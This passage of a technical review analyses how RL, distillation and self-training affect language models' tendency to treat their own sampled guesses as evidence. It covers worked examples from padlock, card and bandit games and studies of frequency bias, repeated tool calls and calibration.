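A user's objection differs from a failed test, however, because users are sometimes wrong. An objection can also remove the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Under the context rules in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a new user message does this but a tool result does not. The model may then have its previous answer without the reasoning that would show whether it calculated or guessed that answer. Practice with tools might not prepare it to respond without that reasoning.

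### One score for a long response

Even when the reward depends on an early guess, it may arrive thousands of tokens later. *DORA* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so an invented fact in the first paragraph receives the same credit or blame as the careful reasoning after it.

This is right on average, since rollouts containing a guess that lowers the chance of success will score lower over many samples. But the signal can be weak. Suppose about half of all rollouts succeed, 95% of rollouts treat an early guess as settled, and doing so lowers the success rate by five percentage points. It would take roughly 8,400 rollouts for the difference in success rates to reach twice its standard error. If the model usually corrects the guess later, the guess barely lowers the success rate, and each successful rollout with such a correction reinforces the guess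 as well as the correction.

RLHF has a partial remedy when it uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO usually includes a value head, an extra output that estimates future reward, whereas GRPO-style methods use the group's average and often have no such estimate. A good value head could register a fall in expected reward at the guess itself. But PPO also applies the KL penalty at each token, as *DeepSeek-R1* notes. If the model replaces the reference model's confident wording with something more cautious, the penalty applies directly to those words, while any benefit reaches them only through the overall score.

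The problem is harder in long agent tasks. In *Composer 2 Technical Report*, a rollout can consist of several generations joined by summaries that the model writes for itself. The model has to treat these summaries as evidence, because they may be the only surviving record of what it found. If a summary records a guess as a finding, the model can't distinguish it from a real finding in the next generation. Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain, which makes good summaries more likely and those that lose critical information less likely. This does reward summaries that the model can rely on, but with a single score it is hard to separate the effect of a bad summary from everything else that went wrong.

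### Narrow training and stale samples

Any correction from training applies directly only to the tasks it covers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* trains specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, as well as writing and general question answering. Composer 2 trains on coding tasks. A question about who wrote an obscure paper is unlike most problems that a program can check.

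There is some evidence that the effects of training on one subject spread to related subjects. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and also tested them on college physics, chemistry and biology. KL settings with unbiased gradients gave better results in both mathematics and science. However, a science exam does not measure whether a model has stopped treating its guesses as evidence. Training on one task can also harm performance on others. DeepSeek combines reasoning, agent and alignment training in one stage to avoid the forgetting that often occurs when training is done in successive stages.

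Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes a model within the domain it is trained on. *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites a growing literature according to which reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. But Cursor found that both the average result and the best of several attempts improved on held-out coding tasks. If the literature is right about other domains, a model that almost never declines to guess may be slow to start declining.

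The choice of tasks can also create the opposite error. For its search training, DeepSeek kept only questions that a set of answering agents had all got wrong. If a model's first answers to such questions are nearly always wrong, it may learn to distrust them. It would then distrust its first answers too much on ordinary questions, where they are more often right.

Stale samples are a smaller concern. In asynchronous training, some machines generate rollouts while others update the weights, so the samples come from slightly older versions of the model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully asynchronous system. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), sampled tokens were on average five versions behind, and the median KL divergence between the sampling and training models was 0.00022 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It was still 0.000087 immediately after a restart, when the weights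 were current. Part of the mismatch comes from software. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the program generating text and the one training the model can give different probabilities even with identical parameters. Some systems limit the mismatch by discarding data. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes leaving stale opening tokens out of the loss and dropping rollouts with too little fresh text.

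Staleness makes the gradient less accurate, but it should not bring back the confound, because the policy also cancels for rollouts from an older version of the model. One of DeepSeek's remedies for staleness could bring it back, because it drops divergent rollouts only when they scored below their group's average, and selecting data by outcome can restore a link between the words and the truth. The effect is probably small, though, because the current model already finds the dropped rollouts much less likely than the older version did.

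Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, departs further from on-policy training. DeepSeek uses its specialist models to write training data for the final model. If a specialist has learned something the final model does not know, its text can reintroduce the confound, just as an informed human author's text can. The specialists all start from the same base model, which limits the difference in knowledge, and further reinforcement learning follows. Whether that later stage removes the error depends on the conditions above.

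### What each breach should leave behind

These predictions compare cases where the model's answers are equally accurate, because a model with good grounds for an answer should stand by it.

| Breach | Where it applies | Predicted residual delusion | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | RLHF; some RLVR | The model keeps much of the reference model's confidence in its own guesses when errors cost little reward | Among models that differ only in β, those with a larger β bet more often on random guesses |
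| Loss on the model's own tokens only | Both, mainly in multi-turn training | The model acts cautiously but still expects the world to confirm its guess | When the model writes the next user or tool turn, that turn confirms its guesses more often than they are right |
| Reward that does not penalise unwarranted confidence | RLHF when raters cannot check; RLVR when a wrong answer costs no more than none | The model states guesses as facts | Confidence stays high on questions where accuracy is low, especially when claims are hard to check |
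| No reply before the reward | Single-turn RLHF and RLVR | The model's first answer counts too heavily against a later correction | The model abandons its own guess less readily than the same guess from a speaker it knows to be uninformed |
| One score for a long response | Both, especially RLVR with long reasoning | Early guesses persist when they rarely change the final score | The model relies on unsupported early claims more in long responses than in short ones |
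| Few training domains | Both | The error persists on unfamiliar tasks, or excessive self-doubt carries over from tasks selected for difficulty | Bets on the model's own answers match its accuracy on trained tasks but not on others |
| Stale samples | Asynchronous RLHF and RLVR | Little or none from staleness alone | Models trained on fresh and on slightly stale samples show similar errors once they earn equal reward |

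## Small models retrained on their own play

Douglas and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim, using a game small enough that anyone can work out what a sound player should believe. They describe training a model on its own outputs as central to RLHF and suggest that such training might make models more capable partly by removing the delusion.

### The padlock game

A padlock has 15 switches, each on or off, and opens when they match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, while the last five change at random. The experts know the whole code, so they flip only the switches that are wrong and finish in at most 15 moves. The record of a game lists the starting positions, the flips in order, and a success token when the lock opens, but not the code.

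Douglas and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on these records. The model can learn the ten fixed digits, but all it can learn about the other five is that an expert who flips a switch is right to flip it. When the model plays, it has to guess at those five, and it then treats each guess as evidence that the switch needed flipping.

Douglas and colleagues explain the resulting error with a smaller padlock that has three unknown switches. If the switches start at 000 and the model flips them one after another, it passes through 100 and 110 to reach 111. The lock stayed shut at the first three of the eight possible codes, so 111 has a one in five chance of being right. They report that the model trained on expert play assigns a probability close to 1 to success.

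They then had the model play, relabelled the games where it did not find the code as failures, and trained it further on its own games. They also trained a separate model only on random play to show what the expert records had contributed.

| Training | Delusion measure | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Expert play | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert play, then the model's own play | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

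The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the probability the model gives to the success token and the correct probability. The first value equals the natural logarithm of 4, which is the result if the model is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. Douglas and colleagues don't show the calculation, so this reading is a guess. If it is right, a value of 0.1773 means the retrained model put the chance of success at either about 53% or about 3%. KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the model still overestimates the chance of success or now underestimates it.

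The share of games won barely changed. The percentages fit 1,667 and 1,746 wins in 10,240 games, and if that was the number of games, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. Both results are also close to 18.75%, the highest win rate possible for a player who, like the experts, never flips a switch twice. Such a player can try at most 6 of the 32 possible codes for the five unknown switches. A player willing to flip switches more than once could win about 34% of games with the same 15 moves. Setting the ten known switches takes five flips on average, and the other ten flips would bring the number of codes tried to 11.

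So the retrained model predicted more accurately whether the lock would open, but had not learned to keep searching when it stayed shut. A likely reason is that a model that imitates experts rarely flips a switch back, so its own games contain few examples of what happens when it does.

### What the theorem proves

The convergence theorem in the same work concerns a different fault, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. Their example is a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds gives a reward of 1. Starting with a heart gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence gives no reward.

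Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and a researcher then asks it to continue as a player who won. One random player in eight chooses three diamonds and wins, while one in four opens with a heart and wins. A third of winners therefore opened with a diamond, so the model does the same a third of the time. This is a mistake, because after opening with a diamond the model would choose two more and be certain to win. It chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest.

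The remedy is to retrain the model on its own winning games and repeat. If π_k is the policy after k rounds, the next policy is

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) × P_k(win | s, a)

where P_k(win | s, a) is how often π_k wins after taking action a in state s. After the first round, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so each further round doubles the odds of a diamond. Its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. The theorem says that in any finite game with a win-or-lose reward at the end, starting from a policy that gives every action some probability in every state, this process converges to an optimal policy. The incoherence, measured as the KL divergence between the policy conditioned on winning and the policy itself, goes to zero.

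This theorem assumes that nothing is hidden from the player. It could be extended to cover a hidden fact by treating the whole history as the state, because averaging over the fact turns it into ordinary randomness in the environment's responses. But the extended theorem would show only that the model's choices become optimal, not that its predictions become accurate. Each round keeps only the winning games, and a model trained only on wins will predict a win whatever it does.

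The argument about delusion is separate and much shorter. It is the single-step case of the cancellation proof, and Douglas and colleagues state the formula for longer games without deriving it. The delusion argument requires training on losses as well as wins, which is why the relabelled failures matter in the padlock experiment.

Each padlock record begins with a token for success or failure, which Douglas and colleagues set to success when they want the model to play well. Ortega and colleagues had warned that conditioning on a goal can itself cause delusion, because choosing the goal is an action and gives no information about θ. For example, a model trained on its own wins and losses in the box game, with the result written first, will still predict a prize in any box if the record starts with "win". Douglas and colleagues do not say how they set the token in the padlock records when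 they measured delusion.

Their other experiment used tic-tac-toe, where the whole board is visible, so it tests the theorem but not the argument about delusion. A model told to win and moving first against a random opponent averaged 0.71, with a win scored as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83. The incoherence measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round, then rose to 4.63 after the second. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies a fall only in the limit.

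The padlock model learned through supervised training to predict its own games, including the outcome token, which RLHF usually leaves out of the loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training a model to predict its own games, including the failures, corrects its predictions. It doesn't test whether reward alone would do the same.

### Correcting the model without a reward

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, which uses no reward and so separates the effect of a model's own samples from the effect of reward. An expert who knows θ watches the learner play. At each step, the learner assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then samples its own action from those probabilities. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and the learner's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. The game then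 continues from the learner's action, not the expert's.

In the five-lever game, the expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time. Suppose the learner first pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Lever 3 is the best lever in only one in 13 of the training games that reach this point, so the expert names it about 14% of the time, and the learner comes to do the same. A learner that imitates recordings would pull lever 3 again about 27% of the time, because in the recordings an expert made the losing pull, and after such a pull lever 3 is the best one a third of the time. Ortega and colleagues prove in their appendix that, in general, the penalty is smallest when the learner's probabilities match the expert's, averaged over θ with every past action treated as an intervention.

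The learner therefore needs no reward to stop treating its actions as evidence, but it may still make bad decisions. In the betting game, where a bet scores +1 for a prize and −3 for a frog, an expert who can see inside the named box bets if it holds the prize and passes if it doesn't. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so it learns to bet half the time and loses an average of 0.5 per round. A deluded model loses 1 per round, and a model trained on reward learns to pass every time and loses nothing. In this game, training on its own samples stops the model from treating its actions as evidence, and reward teaches it how to act when it doesn't know what the box holds. Reward would not help without the model's own samples, because every bet in a record of expert play wins.

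Recordings can't replace the live expert either. Once the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to a recording that starts with the learner's action doesn't solve this, because that recording may come from a game with a different θ.

The procedure closely resembles DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm from 2010 in which an expert also labels the states that a learner reaches. Ortega and colleagues say the two differ in purpose. DAgger addresses the learner's drift into unfamiliar states, and its advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When the expert knows something the learner doesn't, the learner still needs the expert's live labels, however well it predicts the expert's recordings.

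### When the world's replies can correct the error

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of learner over much longer games. In their version of the five-lever game, each pull produces a signal that indicates whether the lever was the right one, and the signal is wrong some fraction of the time. They gave two Bayesian players the same history. The off-policy player treated its past pulls as the expert's, and the on-policy player treated them as interventions. After 2,000 pulls, the on-policy player matched the expert in every setting where the signal carried any information. The off-policy player matched the expert in some settings, but in others it chose a lever at random and pulled it for the rest of the game, which Swamy and colleagues call latching.

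A small change in the settings could switch the off-policy player from success to complete failure. A short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that the expert pulls the right lever, q the probability that it pulls any particular wrong one, and e the error rate of the signal. Suppose the off-policy player has become almost sure of a wrong lever. On each turn, the average change in the log odds of that lever against the right one is

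(p − q) log(p/q) − (p + q)(1 − 2e) log((1 − e)/e)

The first term comes from the player reading its own pulls as the expert's, and the second comes from the signal. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, the first term is 3.14. If the signal is wrong 2% of the time, the second term is 3.46, and the player slowly recovers. If the signal is wrong 4% of the time, the second term is 2.70, and the player becomes surer of the wrong lever with every pull. A less reliable expert makes the first term smaller, which fits the finding that off-policy players succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes.

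Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Plain imitation did worse when the network could see the last five steps than when it could see only the current one. This is a sign of the delusion, since the extra history includes the network's own past actions. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. The comparison used four training runs per method.

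Their theory gives a similar guarantee for methods that cannot query an expert but can try actions in the environment. For both kinds of on-policy method, the average shortfall against the expert over a very long episode depends only on the errors that persist. The bound for off-policy methods adds up all the errors from the start, and for some problems this bound cannot be improved. The on-policy guarantees assume that the hidden fact eventually becomes clear and that the learner can recover from early mistakes, but neither assumption holds for a language model that answers one question and stops.

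### A language model as the expert

In on-policy distillation, a second language model takes the expert's place. The student writes a response, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, trace the method back partly to the work that introduced DAgger. They write the objective as the average, over the student's own prefixes s_t, of

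KL(π_student(· | s_t) ‖ π_teacher(· | s_t))

Minimising this is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token has its own advantage, log π_teacher(a_t | s_t) − log π_student(a_t | s_t). The method is already used at large scale. *Calibrating Teacher--Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Alibaba used it in post-training its Qwen3 models.

Whether this removes the delusion depends on what the teacher has learned. If the student guesses who wrote a paper and the teacher has learned the right name, the teacher's probabilities will favour a correction. If the teacher hasn't learned it either, it may treat the student's guess as evidence, as it would any other text. The student then learns the teacher's delusion from samples the student itself generated.

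Chen and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a teacher model given a repetitive response may continue the repetition. They added a loss that targets such faults, including continuing to write after the final answer. For a student model with 4 billion parameters, the added loss raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 25.8% to 38.9%.

### Teachers that can see the answer

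A newer variant gives the teacher information that the student lacks. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains the reference solution, and the teacher only scores the student's text. In SDPO, which other researchers proposed independently at about the same time, the teacher receives feedback from the environment, such as an error message from the student's code. By design, these methods recreate the gap in the box game between an expert who can see the prize and a player who cannot. Robert and Qader review this family of methods in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026).

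The direction of the KL divergence partly determines what the student learns from such a teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* uses the forward direction, KL(teacher ‖ student). The best student then gives each token the teacher's probability averaged over everything the teacher might have seen, which is also the target in counterfactual teaching.

*PAST* (2026) proves that such a student may learn nothing from a perfect teacher. The task is to write a string of T bits that are all the same. The student writes random bits, and the teacher, which can see the last bit of the student's string, always predicts that bit. The teacher would succeed every time if it wrote the string itself. With T = 10, the student succeeds about once in 500 attempts. Training gives the student neither skill nor false confidence, because at every step the student has no information about the last bit, and the teacher's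 predictions still average 50–50.

The reverse direction, KL(student ‖ teacher), averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities instead. Suppose the box that the student names holds the prize 70% of the time, and the teacher bets with probability 0.99 when it sees a prize and 0.01 when it sees a frog. Under the forward direction, the student learns to bet 70% of the time. Under the reverse direction, its log odds of betting are

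0.7 × log 99 − 0.3 × log 99 = 1.84

so it bets 86% of the time. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, this rises to 94%. A student with no information would still bet half the time, so the reverse direction does not turn a blind guess into certainty. It exaggerates a belief that was already leaning one way.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that privileged teachers cause overconfidence in practice. They asked models to end each answer with a stated confidence. A teacher whose context includes a correct solution and a confidence near 1 will favour a confidence near 1 in the student's text, even though the student had no solution. A teacher with the same solution could avoid this by judging the student's actual answer. It would give low confidence to a wrong answer, and the student would learn from the average of these judgements how often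 it is right.

Zhang and colleagues' results support only part of this argument. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with SDPO and with SDFT, a method whose teacher sees an expert's demonstration, and tested them on science questions and tool use. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. Accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two shrank every time, although they write that distillation widened it. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, the gap fell from 58.7 percentage points to 48.1 with SDFT and to 12.9 with SDPO.

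A clearer sign of harm is that confidence was sometimes no longer higher for right answers than for wrong ones. After SDFT on tool use, the chance that Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 40% to 9%.

The privileged teacher may not be the main cause of the remaining overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO, which has no such teacher, and the calibration error (the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy) was about as large as with SDPO. SDPO had the lower error in three of the four comparisons. A possible explanation is that neither method penalises unwarranted confidence.

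Privileged teachers can also affect how a student reasons. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), the teacher could see a private outline of the solution. When it continued the student's text from points where the two strongly disagreed, it sometimes referred explicitly to the outline. The study concludes that the teacher introduced shortcuts more than it corrected errors. *DOPD* (2026) reports that giving extra information only to the teacher improved performance slightly at first but later made it worse. A student that learns to write as if it had the outline is taking the first step of the delusion, which is to act as if it had seen the missing fact.

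*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns that this may lead to confident wrong answers. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned four models on 800 of their own reasoning traces, generated with such expressions suppressed. All four scored lower on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, for instance, fell from 50% to 30%. Robert and Qader caution that this test has only 30 questions and that scores can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds, so the individual drops are uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's own text does not automatically correct its mistakes, since these traces lacked the doubts that might have led the model to check its work.

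To restore the missing information, Zhang and colleagues sample several responses from the student, check how many are correct, and use that fraction in place of the stated confidence, both in the student's text and in the teacher's context. The student learns how often it is right, and so how much weight its own answer deserves as evidence. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this cut SDPO's calibration error from 0.298 to 0.133 while accuracy rose from 66.2% to 70.9%. It worked less well for Olmo-3-7B on science questions, where confidence still exceeded accuracy by 22.7 points, down from 31.9.

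## Language models playing bandits before and after reinforcement learning

A multi-armed bandit is a game with several levers whose payouts are unknown. The player has to divide its pulls between the lever that has paid best so far and others that might be better. The hidden payouts correspond to θ, and every pull produces a result, so the player's choices show how it weighs its own past actions against their results.

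### How a losing pull raises confidence

In the five-lever game of Ortega and colleagues, a losing pull doubles a lever's odds of being the best if the player reads its own pulls as the expert's. The pull multiplies the odds by 6, and the loss divides them by 3. If the player treats its pulls as interventions, the pull has no effect on the odds and the loss still divides them by 3. After several losses in a row on lever 3, the two readings therefore lead to very different beliefs and choices. A player that imitates the expert and gives lever 3 a probability b of being the best pulls it next with probability 0.1 + 0.5b.

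| Losses in a row on lever 3 | Belief, conditioning | Chance of pulling it again | Belief, intervening | Chance of pulling it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 27% | 0.08 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 35% | 0.03 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 43% | 0.01 | 10% |

After n pulls of a lever, with w wins and l losses, a player that conditions on its own pulls judges that lever 6ⁿ × 3^(w − l) times as likely to be the best as a lever it has never tried. A player that treats its pulls as interventions judges it 3^(w − l) times as likely. The first ratio rises with every pull, even a losing one, so no run of losses can make an untried lever look better to the player that conditions.

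Ortega and colleagues simulated six runs, three for each way of updating, and lever 1 was the best in all of them. In one run, the deluded player pulled lever 3 on 19 of its 20 turns, although it won only five times. After those 20 turns, the payouts alone made lever 3 about 20,000 times less likely to be the best than an untried lever, but counting the player's own pulls as the expert's made it about 31 billion times more likely.

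In another run, the deluded player tried lever 1 for the first time on its tenth turn and won. The payouts so far made lever 1 nine times as likely as lever 2 to be the best. But the player had already pulled lever 2 five times, and counting those pulls as evidence made lever 2 seem 144 times as likely as lever 1. It pulled lever 2 on each of the next nine turns. In the remaining run, it settled on lever 1 early. Over the last five turns of each run, the deluded player chose the best lever 5 times out of 15, and the player that treated its pulls as interventions chose it 14 times.

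A model with this delusion should therefore tend to repeat an action because it is already in the record, even when that action's rewards have been low.

### Three failures in Gemma 2

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, investigated why language models play bandits poorly. They used the instruction-tuned versions, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The prompt describes a room with coloured buttons, lists the button pressed and the reward received at every earlier step, and ends with an instruction to reason briefly and choose a button. Each button's average reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around it. A game lasts 50 steps.

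They describe three failures. One is greediness, which means favouring the best action among the few tried so far instead of trying others. They measured it by coverage, the share of buttons that the model pressed at least once. With ten buttons, the 2B model covered 40% on average and the two larger models covered 65%. Without written reasoning, all three covered about 25%. Coverage stopped growing after roughly ten steps.

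The knowing-doing gap is a failure to act on a correct calculation. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to apply the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the button is pressed more often. The model identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its calculations. When it had done so, it pressed that button 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (Elsewhere in the same work these figures are 89% for correct calculations and 64% for greedy choices.)

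Frequency bias, the failure that resembles the delusion, means choosing the action that occurs most often in the context even when its reward is low. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues used a random player to generate short histories of 2 to 10 steps. They then repeated the last action between 0 and 100 times and calculated the probability the model gave to each of the ten buttons. They sorted the model's choices into the most frequent button, the button with the best reward so far, and all others. If one button was both the most frequent and the best, they counted it as the best, so the "frequent" group includes only choices where another button had done better.

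The 2B model picked the frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. As the number of repeats increased, the 2B model became more certain of the frequent button, whereas the 27B model became less certain of its choice and mostly picked the button with the best reward.

The random player pressed buttons at random, so how often it pressed a button was no evidence that the button was good. The 2B model's preference is therefore an error, whatever its cause. But the model did not sample those presses itself. The experiment tests how a model responds to a history that the prompt presents as its own, and it might respond differently to choices it actually made.

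### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and choices. In each round of training, the model played 16 games from a pool of 512. A form of PPO then raised the probability of the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. The model lost 5 points for an answer with no valid choice. Training ran for 30,000 updates, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

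This setup meets more of the theory's conditions than most RLHF or RLVR does. The reward depends directly on the hidden payouts, the payouts vary from game to game, and the model receives a result after every choice. A model that keeps pressing a bad button because it pressed that button before loses reward up to 50 times in a game.

Training improved play, as measured by regret, the total shortfall against always pressing the best button. Regret fell for both models. The changes in the three failures were less complete:

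| Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Greediness: buttons tried, 2B model, ten buttons | 40% | about 12 points higher |
| Frequency bias: share of choices going to the frequent button after 0–10 repeats, 2B model | 70% | 35% |
| Knowing-doing gap | greedy in 58% of cases with a correct calculation, 27B model | no comparable figure |

Schmied and colleagues write that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the 27B model and report training results only for the two smaller models. Coverage, the share of buttons tried, fell during the first 10,000 updates and then rose. Even after training, the 2B model left about half of the buttons untried. When they added a bonus of 1 point for each new button during training, coverage rose to 70%.

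Frequency bias after short runs of repeats halved, and choices of buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best rose from 8% to 35%. Random choice among ten buttons would pick the frequent one 10% of the time, so a share of 35% is still a strong bias. After many repeats, the frequent button's share stayed high, and the model again became very certain of its choice.

One likely reason is that training never covered such histories. A 50-step game cannot contain 90 repeats of the same action, and the theoretical guarantee applies only to histories that appear in the rollouts. The KL penalty may also have preserved part of the bias, but Schmied and colleagues did not vary β to test this.

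As a supervised baseline, they fine-tuned the 2B model on 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm, and it matched UCB's regret without any reinforcement learning. UCB chooses based only on the visible history, so its records carry no hidden information about the payouts, and the theory predicts that imitating them will not cause the delusion.

### Greediness is a different failure

Greed and delusion both reduce coverage, so a rise in coverage after training does not show that a delusion has shrunk. A deluded player gives the payouts too little weight, whereas a greedy player follows them too closely. A greedy player could treat every past pull as an intervention, calculate the right averages, and still never try a new lever.

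Reinforcement learning can also make a model greedier. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on five-lever bandits without a KL penalty. When they used the game's own payouts as the reward, the 7B model's average reward over 50 steps rose from 0.55 to 0.81, and its share of greedy choices rose from 49% to 78%. In games of 300 steps, the trained model sometimes permanently stopped choosing the best lever by step 150, which never happened with the untrained model.

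That failure occurred in 3 of the trained model's 64 games (4.7%), so the difference from zero could be chance. The increase in greedy choices is much larger. Gemma 2 showed the opposite result, probably because the two models started with different faults. Gemma 2B settled on a few buttons too soon, while the untrained Qwen model chose the lever with the highest reward less than half the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward over the length of the training games, which meant more exploration for Gemma 2B and less for Qwen.

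### Copying as a rival explanation

The delusion would make a model repeat frequent actions, but so would a simpler mechanism. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a string that has appeared 50 times is likely to come next, whatever it refers to. A model with this habit would press the frequent button without inferring whether the player who pressed it knew the payouts. Schmied and colleagues compare frequency bias to "copycat" bias in imitation learning and suggest that it comes from supervised pretraining, an origin that would fit either mechanism.

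The effect of model size supports copying as the explanation for frequency bias. The bias nearly disappeared between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, whereas a better predictor should infer more from the choices of a player it takes to be informed. Ortega and colleagues also argue that a more expressive model doesn't remove the delusion. The comparison isn't decisive, because the larger model may also have been better at recognising from the prompt that the player had no inside knowledge.

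In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tried to separate the effect of a repeated string from the effect of its meaning. He gave six instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a failed tool call and its error message. The record made the models more likely to repeat the call, whose probability among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure. The call's presence in the context accounted for 83% of the effect. Marking the call as a failure made a repeat slightly more likely for tool calls and slightly less likely in a second task, repairing programs.

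Gumaan attributes the 83% to copying, but a deluded model would also respond to the call's presence, because it would take the call as the choice of someone who knew what to do. In the five-lever game, a deluded player who has pulled lever 3 but not yet seen the result raises its chance of pulling it again from 20% to 40%. The two explanations differ once the result arrives, because a loss lowers the deluded player's chance to 27%. If the best lever never lost, a loss would rule out lever 3. An error message for a malformed call is almost as conclusive, so a model that merely trusted the caller too much should have dropped the call, but Gumaan's models repeated it.

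His remedies also suggest that copying is the better explanation in models this small. Instructing the model not to repeat the call did not change the effect, while replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of it.

### Repetition when the actions are the model's own

Gumaan created the failed calls himself by altering correct ones, so the models had rarely been inclined to make them. But when a model has sampled an action itself, whatever led it to choose that action may lead it to choose it again.

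*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B repeated its latest tool call while solving coding tasks. The study took 300 histories from the model's own runs and made two versions of each, one with the latest call and its result and one without them. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included the call and its result, and in 48.8% when it didn't. Simple copying would have made repetition more common when the call was included. The included result showed that the model already had the answer, and this outweighed any tendency to copy.

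Even with its full history in view, the model repeated a call and got the same result at least once in 29.0% of tasks. When a summary replaced older steps, the model did so in 57.3% of tasks. In 25.2% of these summarised runs, it repeated a call that its context still contained word for word. Copying or misplaced trust in the earlier call could explain those repeats, because forgetting and a need for new information do not.

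A GRPO run that penalised each repeated call lowered the share of tasks with a repeat from 57.3% to 15.0%. With DPO, the share was 6.1%, using pairs that contrasted a repeated call with what the model itself later did to get out of the loop. Both methods target repetition directly, so they show that a model can learn to stop repeating itself, but not that it would learn this from ordinary task reward.

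In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a search agent trained by supervised fine-tuning often failed by repeating a query or revisiting a page. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer and no penalty for repetition reduced these repeats. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning on household and shopping tasks still repeated invalid actions and fell into loops until an added reward discouraged actions that brought no new information. Task reward can therefore reduce repetition, but it does not do so reliably.

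Larger commercial models also repeat losing choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 played a game with two options that each paid out 25% of the time. At temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of their losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. This resembles the deluded player that stayed with lever 3.

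But the rigidity could have other causes. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first, and they almost always began with option X. At temperature 0, a small preference for X is enough to produce the same choice every time. The game also didn't test whether rigidity reduces reward. Sticking with one option lost nothing when both gave equal rewards, and in the version where one option was better, that option was X.

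### What would separate copying from delusion

Measuring repetition more precisely will not settle the question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits choices with a term for the tendency to repeat the previous action, which separates habit from a response to rewards. But in the five-lever game, each pull also raises the deluded player's confidence by a fixed factor of 6, whatever the result. The fitted term would include the effects of both habit and this added confidence.

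It is better to ask the model how likely a lever is to pay out, because the delusion changes what the model believes about the lever, whereas copying changes only which lever it pulls. In the five-lever game, any lever's chance of paying out is 35% at the start. After one losing pull, a deluded player estimates that lever's chance at 42%, and a sound player estimates it at 29%. A model that only copies would also estimate 29% but pull the lever anyway.

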